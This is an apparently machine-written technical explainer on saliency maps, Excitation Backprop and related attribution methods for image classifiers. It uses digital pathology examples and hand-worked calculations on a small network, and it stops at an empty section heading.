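# Saliency maps, Excitation Backprop and meaningful perturbations: explaining which image regions drive a neural network's prediction

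## The classifier, the heatmap and the pathology slide

Saliency maps, Excitation Backprop and meaningful perturbations are three methods for explaining why a neural network put an image into a particular category. Each method takes a trained network and a single image, and returns a heatmap that scores each region of the image by its importance to the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced Excitation Backprop, and *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the perturbation method.

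People want such maps because a network can do well on a test set by exploiting some accident of the data, and its accuracy alone won't reveal this. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) treats explanation as part of validation for this reason. This worry is more serious in medicine. *Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström, 2020), where XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence, names all three methods together and describes the hope that pathologists will be reassured if they can see that a network detected a tumour by relying on the parts of the image that contain tumour cells.

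For that hope to hold, the heatmap has to show what the network used, and the network has to use what a pathologist would. If the heatmap is a poor guide to the network, red patches on the tumour cells confirm neither condition, even though they seem to confirm both.

### What the network computes

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers (three per pixel for a colour picture) and returns one number for each category. A neural network computes these numbers with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Image networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). Without a nonlinear function, each output would be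 a single weighted sum of the inputs, and one could explain a prediction by listing each input's weight times its value.

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the sign of the weight alone determines whether an active unit raises or lowers the next unit's sum. Zhang and colleagues call a connection excitatory if its weight is zero or more and inhibitory if it is negative.

The networks are convolutional. In most layers, each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and colours. Closer to the output, units cover larger areas with less spatial precision and tend to respond to objects and their parts.

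The last layer produces the class scores. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used had 1,000 of them, one for each category in its training set of 1.2 million photographs. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities, a final step called the softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

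This step matters for explanation because the probability of a class depends on the scores of all the classes. Suppose a network gives "tumour" a score of 4 and "healthy" a score of 1. The probability of tumour is then about 95%. If a change to the image lowers the healthy score to −1, the probability of tumour rises above 99%, although the tumour score hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they generated artificial images to represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other scores. They therefore optimised the class score. When they tried the probability instead, the images showed the class less clearly. A heatmap for the score may likewise differ from one for the probability, so it needs to be clear which of the two a heatmap explains.

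The weights come from training. A program runs labelled images through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Backpropagation finds those directions by starting at the output and working down, using the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above. At a ReLU, the derivative passes back unchanged if the unit's sum was positive and becomes zero otherwise. With the weights held fixed, the same backward pass can continue to the pixels and compute the rate at which a class score would change with each of them. Other explanation methods also work backward from the output to the image, but use a different rule to calculate what each layer passes down.

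A network with three inputs is enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. Let an image consist of three regions, each summed up in one number, with values x = (2, 1, 1). Two hidden units, h1 and h2, lie between the image and the tumour score S, and all the biases are zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − x3) = ReLU(2 + 2 − 1) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2
- S = 2·h1 − h2 = 6 − 2 = 4

Both sums are positive, so both units are active. Region 1 feeds only h1, which counts towards tumour. Region 2 feeds both h1 and h2, and h2 counts against tumour, so region 2 pushes the score both up and down. Region 3 lowers h1 and raises h2, and both effects reduce the tumour score. Even here, there is no obvious single answer to which region drives the prediction.

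### What a heatmap can be asked

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, define a heatmap as a rule that assigns each pixel a value based on the image, the classifier and the pixel's position. They deliberately leave open what the value means.

All three methods give post-hoc explanations, meaning they analyse a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose structure makes its reasoning readable, such as one that grades a tumour from a few measured quantities with visible weights. Post-hoc methods are appealing largely because they work on networks that weren't designed to be readable. However, the heatmap depends on the explanation method, so a second method applied to the same network and image may produce a different one. Montavon and colleagues also aim only for a functional understanding,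 in which an explanation collects the input features that contributed to a decision without trying to describe the network's internal mechanism.

"Which regions drive the prediction?" can then mean at least three things.

A saliency map uses the gradient to show sensitivity, meaning where a small change to the image would alter the score. Samek and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues both insist that this is narrower than it sounds. For a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make this image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

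An explanation can identify which regions supplied the positive evidence for the class in the image as it is. Excitation Backprop looks for these regions by following the excitatory connections from the output back towards the image. It divides the score, or a quantity standing in for it, among the regions without considering a different image.

A heatmap can also show which regions the score would fall without. Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose deletion makes the score drop sharply. A photograph has no natural "nothing" to put in the gap, so the answer depends on the fill, which may be a constant colour, noise or blur. More generally, they argue that what an explanation means depends on how the input is changed.

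These questions can have different answers for the same network and image, even when every method works correctly. For example, a network's tumour score might rise with the amount of tumour in view but reach its maximum at one cluster of cells. If an image contains two clusters, a slight change to either leaves the score at its maximum, so sensitivity is zero on both. Yet both clusters are evidence for tumour. Removing one doesn't change the score, because the other is enough to keep it at the maximum, but removing both lowers it. Someone who used a sensitivity map to find the tumour evidence would wrongly conclude that there isn't any.

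Evidence can also lie in the empty parts of an image. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that colours in the entire digit explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8 or a 9. Much of that difference is the missing stroke on the left. Outlining the object is therefore not the same as explaining the decision, and this distinction matters even more when the object is a cell.

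### Faithfulness and expert agreement

Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap shows what the model uses, while expert agreement is the degree to which it matches the regions an expert marks as relevant.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and notes that an explanation can have either without the other. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program. For pathology, Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, separate "causal validity" (whether altering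 the highlighted region changes the prediction) from "causability" (whether the explanation fits what is known about the tissue). They hold that clinical trust needs both.

A heatmap can accurately show what a network relies on and, for that very reason, disagree with a pathologist. Suppose that most tumour slides in a training set came from one scanner with a slight colour cast, and that the network learned the cast. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task. A faithful heatmap would highlight the cast, or empty background that shows it, and a pathologist would reject the map at a glance. Innani and colleagues list staining batches, scanner colour profiles, slide background and pen marks among the cues that networks trained on slides can pick up.

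Suppose instead that a procedure shades every large dark nucleus without using the network. The pathologist would approve of its maps, even if someone replaced the network with a different one. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that what people already know about a task is independent of the model, so comparing an explanation with that knowledge can't by itself test a claim about the model.

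Agreement with an expert is easy to measure once the expert has marked the image, but faithfulness is harder to measure. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) counts an explanation as faithful if the features it ranks highest are important to the model's prediction and those it ranks lowest are less so. This definition is sensible, but "important" could refer to sensitivity, evidence or the effect of removal. A map can show the gradient accurately and still be a poor predictor of what happens when a region is removed. In practice, researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

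### From the glass slide to the tile

Pathology is a good field for examining explanation methods, because its experts can describe in some detail what they look at. A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, mounts it on a glass slide and stains it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours the cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a digital copy of the slide, called a whole-slide image.

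In tumour cells, a pathologist pays particular attention to the nucleus. Abel, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers*, list changes in its size, shape, colour and texture, in the nucleoli (small dense bodies inside it) and in the ratio of nucleus to surrounding cytoplasm. Pathologists also consider how much these features vary between cells within a tumour, and the number and appearance of dividing cells. Some of these differences can be measured. *Computational analysis of morphological and molecular features in gastric cancer tissues* reports that, among more than 12,000 nuclei counted, those from cancer tissue were larger and more strongly stained. Pathologists also judge tissue at lower magnification, by how its cells are arranged into glands and layers.

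A whole-slide image can contain billions of pixels and thousands of nuclei. It won't fit into the memory of the graphics processors that train neural networks, so developers cut it into tiles, small squares that a network can process one at a time.

What a heatmap can show depends a good deal on how detailed the labels are. The least detailed label, such as "contains tumour", covers a whole slide. *PathBench-MIL* (2025) explains that most labels in the field exist only at this level because finer ones take up pathologists' time. Developers usually respond with multiple instance learning, in which a slide is treated as a bag of tiles with a single label and the network learns during training which tiles carry the information. Tile labels are more specific. A pathologist can outline regions of tumour and of other tissue, and every tile cut from a region takes that region's label. But a tile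 labelled "tumour" may also contain immune cells, connective tissue and blood vessels, and the label doesn't distinguish these from the tumour cells. A network could learn to give the right answer from any of them. Only an annotation of each cell shows where the tumour cells are.

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, had both kinds of annotation. They trained networks on 200-by-200-pixel tiles labelled from outlined regions. For evaluation, a pathologist annotated the individual cells in a few larger fields, 1,000 to 2,000 pixels on a side, all held out of training.

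| Tumour type | Patients' cases | Labelled tiles | Share labelled tumour | Cells annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 3,961 |
| Breast carcinoma | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 1,803 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 2,722 |

The networks were trained without cell annotations, so if a heatmap separates tumour cells from their neighbours inside a tile, that distinction can't have come from the labels.

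The annotations also have limits. Hägele and colleagues left out cells that were too ambiguous to identify, or that the cut through the tissue had made unclear, so the comparison excludes the hardest cells. *Feature analysis of cell nuclear chromatin distribution in support of cervical cytology* notes that assessments of abnormal nuclei can vary with the person making them, so an experiment measures agreement only with the particular experts who made its annotations.

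## Saliency maps from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start with a class score that is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a bias, S_c(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w holds a weight for each value and b is the bias. The size of a weight determines how much the score moves when that value changes, and they take it as the pixel's importance to the class.

A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves almost like one. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score around an image I₀ by its value there plus a linear term:

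S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The weights are now the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, which together form the gradient. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel shifts the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

To make the map, a program runs the image forward through the network, picks a class and computes the derivative of that class's score with respect to each pixel value in a single backward pass. It then takes the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives (for red, green and blue), and the map keeps the largest absolute value. In their paper, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

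In the three-region network from the previous section, S = 2·h1 − h2, so the backward pass brings a signal of 2 to h1 and −1 to h2. Both units are active and let it through:

- region 1: 2 × 1 = 2
- region 2: 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3
- region 3: 2 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −3

The gradient is (2, 3, −3), and the saliency map takes the absolute values, (2, 3, 3). Region 3 is evidence against a tumour, but its saliency is the same as region 2's and higher than region 1's.

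### Class score or probability

The gradient had served as an explanation before, as Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, differentiated the probability of a class and kept the sign. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score. Their stated reason concerns only the artificial class images, but the derivative of the softmax shows that the choice matters for heatmaps too:

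∂P_c/∂I = P_c · (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂I)

The sum is an average of the slopes of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities. The probability's gradient is therefore zero in a region that raises every score equally, however much that region raises the score of the class in question. The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, it equals the difference between the two slopes multiplied by P(1 − P), which is about 0.048 at a probability of 95% and 0.007 at 99.3%.

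Explaining the probability is reasonable if one wants to know why the network gave "tumour" a higher probability than "healthy", but the class score is better for finding what affects the tumour score itself.

### Sign, slope and single pixels

Using a saliency map to judge which pixels matter assumes that the gradient at the given image measures importance, that its sign can be ignored, and that pixels can be considered one at a time.

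In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that ignoring the gradient's sign and using absolute values gave clearer saliency maps on ordinary photographs. They consider a classifier that recognises a ball whether it is dark on a bright background or white on a dark one. Brightening the dark ball lowers the score and brightening the white ball raises it, so the sign depends on the ball's colour. The handwritten digits in their data were always white, so a positive derivative indicated support for the class. Stained tissue is probably closer to the digits, because haematoxylin consistently makes nuclei darker than their surroundings.

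In some data, most of the useful information is in the derivative's sign, which is lost when absolute values are taken. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive derivatives, and all five known to counteract them had mostly negative ones.

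Fong and Vedaldi object to using the gradient at all. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w for every image. Photographs of a robin and an empty sky would have the same map, so the map can't show which parts of either photograph matter. They argue that the nonlinearity of a real network reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and that this can explain why saliency maps are diffuse, with strong values in regions with no obvious relevance.

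The three-region network has this problem too. When both hidden units are active, its score is 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 3·x3, so every such image has the map (2, 3, 3). In the image (5, 0, 1), region 2 is empty and region 1 supplies all the evidence for tumour, but the map still gives region 2 the higher value. The map is correct about sensitivity, since adding something to region 2 would raise the score faster than adding the same amount to region 1, but it is a poor account of what the network found in this image.

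The usual solution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi derive this from the idea of deleting parts of an image. They multiply the image by a mask, whose values range from 0 (remove the pixel) to 1 (keep it), and differentiate the score with respect to the mask at the point where every mask value is 1. The result is gradient times input, which shows how the score starts to change as each pixel fades towards zero. For the original image (2, 1, 1) it gives (4, 3, −3). Region 1 now ranks first and region 3 counts against tumour. The values add up to exactly the score, 4, because this network has no biases. For (5, 0, 1) the result is (10, 0, −3), with a value of 0 for the empty region.

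Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps any pixel with the value zero out of the heatmap. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, gradient times input will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. The multiplication can also add sharp edges that come from the photograph and not from the network. On a pathology slide with the same encoding, the darkest nuclei would get the smallest multipliers and blank glass the largest. Many developers shift the pixel values before training, as Simonyan and colleagues did when they centred their images on zero, but then pixels of the average colour can't be highlighted.

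Neither version handles combinations of pixels well. In the three-region image, setting region 1 to zero lowers the score by 4 and setting region 2 to zero lowers it by 3, as gradient times input predicts. Setting both to zero lowers it by 5 instead of the predicted 7, because h1 reaches zero and can't go any lower. No heatmap with one number per region can reproduce all three results by adding those numbers.

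Saliency maps can also obscure small effects spread over many pixels. A 224-by-224 tile has 50,176 pixels. If the tumour score has a slope of 0.001 at each of them, a colour shift of 0.1 across the tile raises the score by about 5. On the map, those pixels would look like background beside a few pixels with much larger slopes. A saliency map could therefore easily fail to reveal that a network uses a scanner's colour cast as a shortcut.

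### Saturation and integrated gradients

The tumour score in the earlier example saturates. It reaches its maximum at one cluster of cells and then stays flat, so its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with a network of one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Let x be the amount of tumour in view, measured in clusters. With two clusters, the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input.

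Baehrens and colleagues had already run into this problem at the centre of a cluster of data points, where their class probability reached its maximum and its derivative was zero. They proposed using second derivatives to find the most influential direction there, but acknowledged that this doesn't help where the probability is completely flat.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects slopes from outside the flat region. It starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. It averages each pixel's derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

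IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. Two equal clusters would get 0.5 each. The values always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. In practice, a program adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total against the score difference.

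The new assumption is that the baseline represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image with a score near zero and nothing recognisable in it, and concede that random noise fits this description as well as black does. Pixels that match the baseline get zero, so with a black baseline the black ball disappears from the map again. On a slide, areas without tissue look like bright glass, so black is an odd choice, and a white baseline would favour different pixels. The method also relies on the network's response to dimmed images, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

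Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. For the function min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero attributes everything to x1, while another method with the same total attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

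Saliency maps typically look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle arises because the derivatives fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter, though they allow that the network might really depend on scattered pixels. To check, they changed an image in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network (Inception v3, a convolutional classifier) assigned the correct class at every step, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed substantially.

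SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations by adding random Gaussian noise to each of n copies of the image and taking the mean of their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, with little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged by eye that the smoothed maps were more coherent than plain gradient maps. However, a map could also look tidier because smoothing removed something the network does use.

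The method assumes that the network's behaviour on noisy copies represents its behaviour on the original. The best noise level varies from image to image, so the user has to choose it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, and these samples add further noise, at a proportion of up to 12.6% by its estimate. Averaging doesn't solve saturation either, because if all the noisy copies lie on the plateau, their mean slope is still zero.

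### Other rules at the ReLU

Another way to get cleaner pictures is to change the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to trained classifiers to project a chosen unit's activity back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet performs the same operations as backpropagation in convolutional and max-pooling layers (a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood). The two differ at the ReLU, where backpropagation passes a signal back only if the unit was active in the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it back only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active.

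Guided Backprop, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both conditions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the three rules side by side as formulas. Applied to the three-region network, they produce these values:

| Rule | A signal passes a ReLU if | Image (2, 1, 1) | Image (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
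| Gradient | the unit was active | (2, 3, −3) | (0, −1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (2, 4, −2) | (2, 4, −2) |
| Guided Backprop | both hold | (2, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |

For the first image, the deconvnet and Guided Backprop both discard the negative signal at h2, which is part of the evidence against tumour, so the value for region 2 rises from 3 to 4. The deconvnet also returns the same values for both images. In larger networks its maps vary between images, because Zeiler and Fergus record the positions of the largest values in each max-pooling layer and send the signal back to those positions. Springenberg and colleagues replaced max-pooling with ordinary convolutions, so their network had no such positions to record.

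The gradient depends only on the function that a network computes, a useful property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. These altered rules lack it. For inputs of zero or more, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are the same function, and at x = 0.5 both have a slope of 1. Guided Backprop and the deconvnet both give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Their maps therefore depend partly on how a network is wired, even where the wiring makes no difference to its predictions.

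Sharp maps are a weak argument for either rule. Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backprop produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but was the worst at distinguishing between two objects in the same photograph. Later researchers tested whether such maps depend on the trained weights at all.

### Gradients on current networks

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information from patches across the whole image. Gradients still work on them, but the maps look different. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computed gradient-based heatmaps for two convolutional networks and for ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches. The transformer's heatmaps consistently showed the patch grid, often with nearly uniform values inside each patch. This loses detail that would matter to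 a pathologist examining the texture of a nucleus.

Gradient maps can also be less stable on a transformer than on a convolutional network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformers or transformer hybrids. One of its measures is how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, so lower values mean steadier maps. The plain gradient scored 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Gradient times input was a little less stable on both networks (0.91 and 3.29), and SmoothGrad was much more stable (0.24 and 0.70).

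SmoothGrad was steadier than the plain gradient on all eight networks, which fits its purpose. But Nishankar and colleagues don't claim that this difference is statistically significant, and their figures come from a single random seed. They also took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, so the benchmark can't show whether keeping the sign helps. Their standard measure of faithfulness was close to zero for every method and didn't distinguish between them, so SmoothGrad's steadier maps may be no more faithful than the plain gradient's.

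The plain gradient remains in use because it is fast to compute. In the same benchmark it took about 32 milliseconds per image, compared with 480 milliseconds for integrated gradients and 11 seconds for a method that slides a blank patch over the image and records each drop in the score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging when the user has access to the network's weights. Researchers also compare other methods with them. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation and checks its results against the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

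*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) addresses the instability by changing how networks are trained. It trains them on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, and smooths their internal feature maps. It tests only convolutional networks on mid-sized datasets and leaves transformers to future work. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training on noisy images made the maps cleaner. Both approaches produce a new network with different weights, so the clearer maps don't explain the predictions of a classifier that a hospital already uses.

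## Excitation Backprop

A saliency map can be blank on a region that supplied all the evidence for a class, as it was for the two clusters of tumour cells on the plateau. Excitation Backprop instead divides up the evidence found in the image, without measuring the effect of changing the image. It assigns the chosen class a probability of 1 and passes that probability down through the network. Each unit divides the probability it receives among the inputs that excited it, and the total that reaches a region is that region's value on the heatmap.

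### Selective Tuning and the probabilistic contest

The method comes from research on human and primate vision. *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, a 1995 paper by Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues, argues that attention makes visual search more efficient by tuning the network of neurons that processes an image. In this Selective Tuning model, a first sweep carries the image up through the layers. A second sweep starts from a chosen neuron at the top, selects the most relevant of the neurons feeding it, and repeats this layer by layer on the way down. Each selection is winner-take-all, so the neurons that aren't selected drop out. *Attending to visual motion* (Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues, 2005) lists this coarse-to-fine selection among the model's key characteristics, together with inhibition that suppresses signals around the attended item.

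Zhang and colleagues kept the top-down competition between neurons but made its outcome random. Every active excitatory input has some probability of winning, and the map records these probabilities, whereas the original competition puts a neuron either in the map or out of it. The graded values preserve the small differences between two classes' maps that the contrastive version of the method depends on. Excitation Backprop leaves the forward-pass activations unchanged, so it has no equivalent of the suppression around an attended item.

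Zhang and colleagues write that they ultimately want maps that locate objects as well as explain decisions. A map that explains a decision may not locate the object. In their example, a classifier trained on the tags of web images produced a map for "father" that fell mostly on the child in the picture. The map fails to locate the father, but it may still be a correct explanation. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier's concept of a father depends heavily on a child being present.

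### The marginal winning probability

Suppose that unit i has won in its layer. Let a_j be the activation of unit j in the layer below and w_ji the weight of its connection to i. The conditional winning probability, or the chance that j wins next, is

P(j | i) = a_j·w_ji / Σ_k a_k·w_ki if w_ji ≥ 0, and P(j | i) = 0 if w_ji < 0

where the sum covers only the inputs with non-negative weights. Zhang and colleagues interpret the weight as the feature that unit i is looking for and the activation as how strongly that feature is present. An input therefore needs both to get a large share. If none of the excitatory inputs is active, the sum is zero, and the method sets all the shares to zero.

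A unit can receive probability from several units above it. Its marginal winning probability (MWP) adds these up:

P(j) = Σ_i P(j | i)·P(i)

Excitation Backprop starts from a probability distribution over the output units, usually with all the probability on one class, and works down through the network one layer at a time.

The MWP also describes a random walk. A walker starts at the output, picks one of its excitatory inputs at random according to the shares, moves there and repeats this until it reaches the bottom layer, where it stays. This process is an absorbing Markov chain. Zhang and colleagues interpret the MWP as the expected number of visits to a unit. In a feedforward network, the walker can't return to a unit it has left, so this number equals the probability that it visits the unit. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), which extends the method to recurrent networks, describes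 the total probability as preserved from layer to layer. This does not hold if a walk reaches a unit with no active excitatory input.

In the three-region network with x = (2, 1, 1), the tumour score is S = 2·h1 − h2. Only h1 has a positive weight in S, so the walk always moves to h1. Region 1 contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to h1, region 2 contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and region 3 is excluded because its weight is negative. The MWP map is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). For the image (5, 0, 1), the MWP map is (1, 0, 0), whereas the saliency map ranked the empty region 2 highest.

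### Five steps for each layer

Zhang and colleagues compute the MWPs of a whole layer at once. Here are their five steps for the bottom layer of the three-region network, where h1 has an MWP of 1 and h2 has an MWP of 0:

1. Set every negative weight to zero. The weights into h1 change from (1, 2, −1) to (1, 2, 0), and those into h2 remain (0, 1, 1).
2. Run the layer forward with these weights and no bias. This gives each upper unit's total excitatory input, 4 for h1 and 2 for h2.
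3. Divide each upper unit's MWP by its total, which gives 1/4 = 0.25 and 0/2 = 0.
4. Send these values back down through the positive weights. The three regions receive 0.25, 0.5 and 0.
5. Multiply each by the region's own activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The second and fourth steps take most of the time. They require about as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass through the layer, so Excitation Backprop needs roughly twice as much computation as a gradient over the same layers.

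Convolutional, fully connected and average-pooling layers use these steps. A ReLU has only one input, so it passes its probability on unchanged. An inactive unit receives no probability because its share is multiplied by its activation, which is zero. A max-pooling unit passes all its probability to the position that supplied the largest value. Some older networks have a layer that rescales each activation by a positive factor computed from its neighbours, and Excitation Backprop ignores this factor.

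Zhang and colleagues stop the calculation at an intermediate layer, before it reaches the pixels. Centring an image on zero makes some pixel values negative, and the formula can't use negative activations. They then add up the MWPs of all the units at each position in that layer and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The user must choose that layer, and higher layers give coarser maps. Zhang and colleagues chose a different layer for each of their three networks by testing candidates on held-out images. In GoogleNet, one of these networks, the last convolutional output has only 7 positions along the shorter side. On a 224-by-224 tile, each position covers a block 32 pixels wide, which may be larger than a nucleus. The units at that position also respond to pixels outside the block, so even a sharp boundary on the grid is only approximate in the tissue. Choosing the layer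 whose maps best locate labelled objects favours agreement with experts and may not improve faithfulness.

### The contrastive map

MWP maps for different classes can look alike. Zhang and colleagues used GoogleNet to compute maps for a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The MWP map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra.

To correct this, they imagine a second output unit for "not elephant" whose weights are those of the elephant unit with the signs reversed, so the units that inhibited "elephant" excite "not elephant". They subtract the MWP map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant" and set the negative values to zero. The resulting contrastive MWP map picks out the elephant in the photograph much more clearly.

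The method doesn't need a full pass for each map, because the MWP is linear in the signal at the top. The shares P(j | i) depend on the weights and the activations, both of which the forward pass has already fixed, so doubling the probability at the top doubles it everywhere below. If P₀ is the starting distribution and P₁, P₂, … are the matrices of shares for successive layers, the two maps are

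C = P₀·P₁·P₂·…·Pₙ₋₁ and C̄ = P₀·P̄₁·P₂·…·Pₙ₋₁

Only the top matrix differs, since only the top weights change sign. The difference is therefore

C − C̄ = P₀·(P₁ − P̄₁)·P₂·…·Pₙ₋₁

A program computes the first step twice, subtracts one result from the other, and propagates the difference down through the remaining layers once. It must keep the negative values until the end, because setting them to zero earlier would break the linearity.

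For "not tumour" in the three-region network, the score is −2·h1 + h2, so the walk goes to h2. Regions 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0, 1 and 1 to h2, which gives the map (0, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from the "tumour" map, (0.5, 0.5, 0), leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the positive part, (0.5, 0, 0), is the contrastive map. Sending the difference down in one pass gives the same result. The hidden units start with (1, −1), and the values become (0.25, −0.5) after the third step, (0.25, 0, −0.5) after the fourth and (0.5, 0, −0.5) after the fifth.

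Cancellation can't happen at the layer just below the output, because no unit there excites both a class and its negation. It happens in lower layers, where walks from both outputs meet, as they do in region 2. In the photograph, the units where they meet presumably represent features that many animals share. As long as no probability is lost on the way, each map sums to 1, so their difference sums to 0 and must contain positive values unless the two maps are identical.

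This trick wouldn't work for saliency maps. Reversing the top weights reverses the sign of the gradient but leaves its absolute values at (2, 3, 3), so subtracting one map from the other gives zero everywhere. Excitation Backprop gives different maps for a class and its negation because it treats positive and negative weights differently. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy in locating objects fell sharply without the normalisation.

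The contrastive map shows where the evidence for a class is most distinctive, not how much each region contributed. It gives region 2 a value of 0, yet removing region 2 lowers the tumour score from 4 to 1. The subtraction hides this contribution because both walks start with a probability of 1, even though h1 adds 6 to the score and h2 takes away only 2. A small amount of evidence against the class can therefore cancel a large amount for it. Zhang and colleagues observe that the map usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object.

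### The same rule in layer-wise relevance propagation

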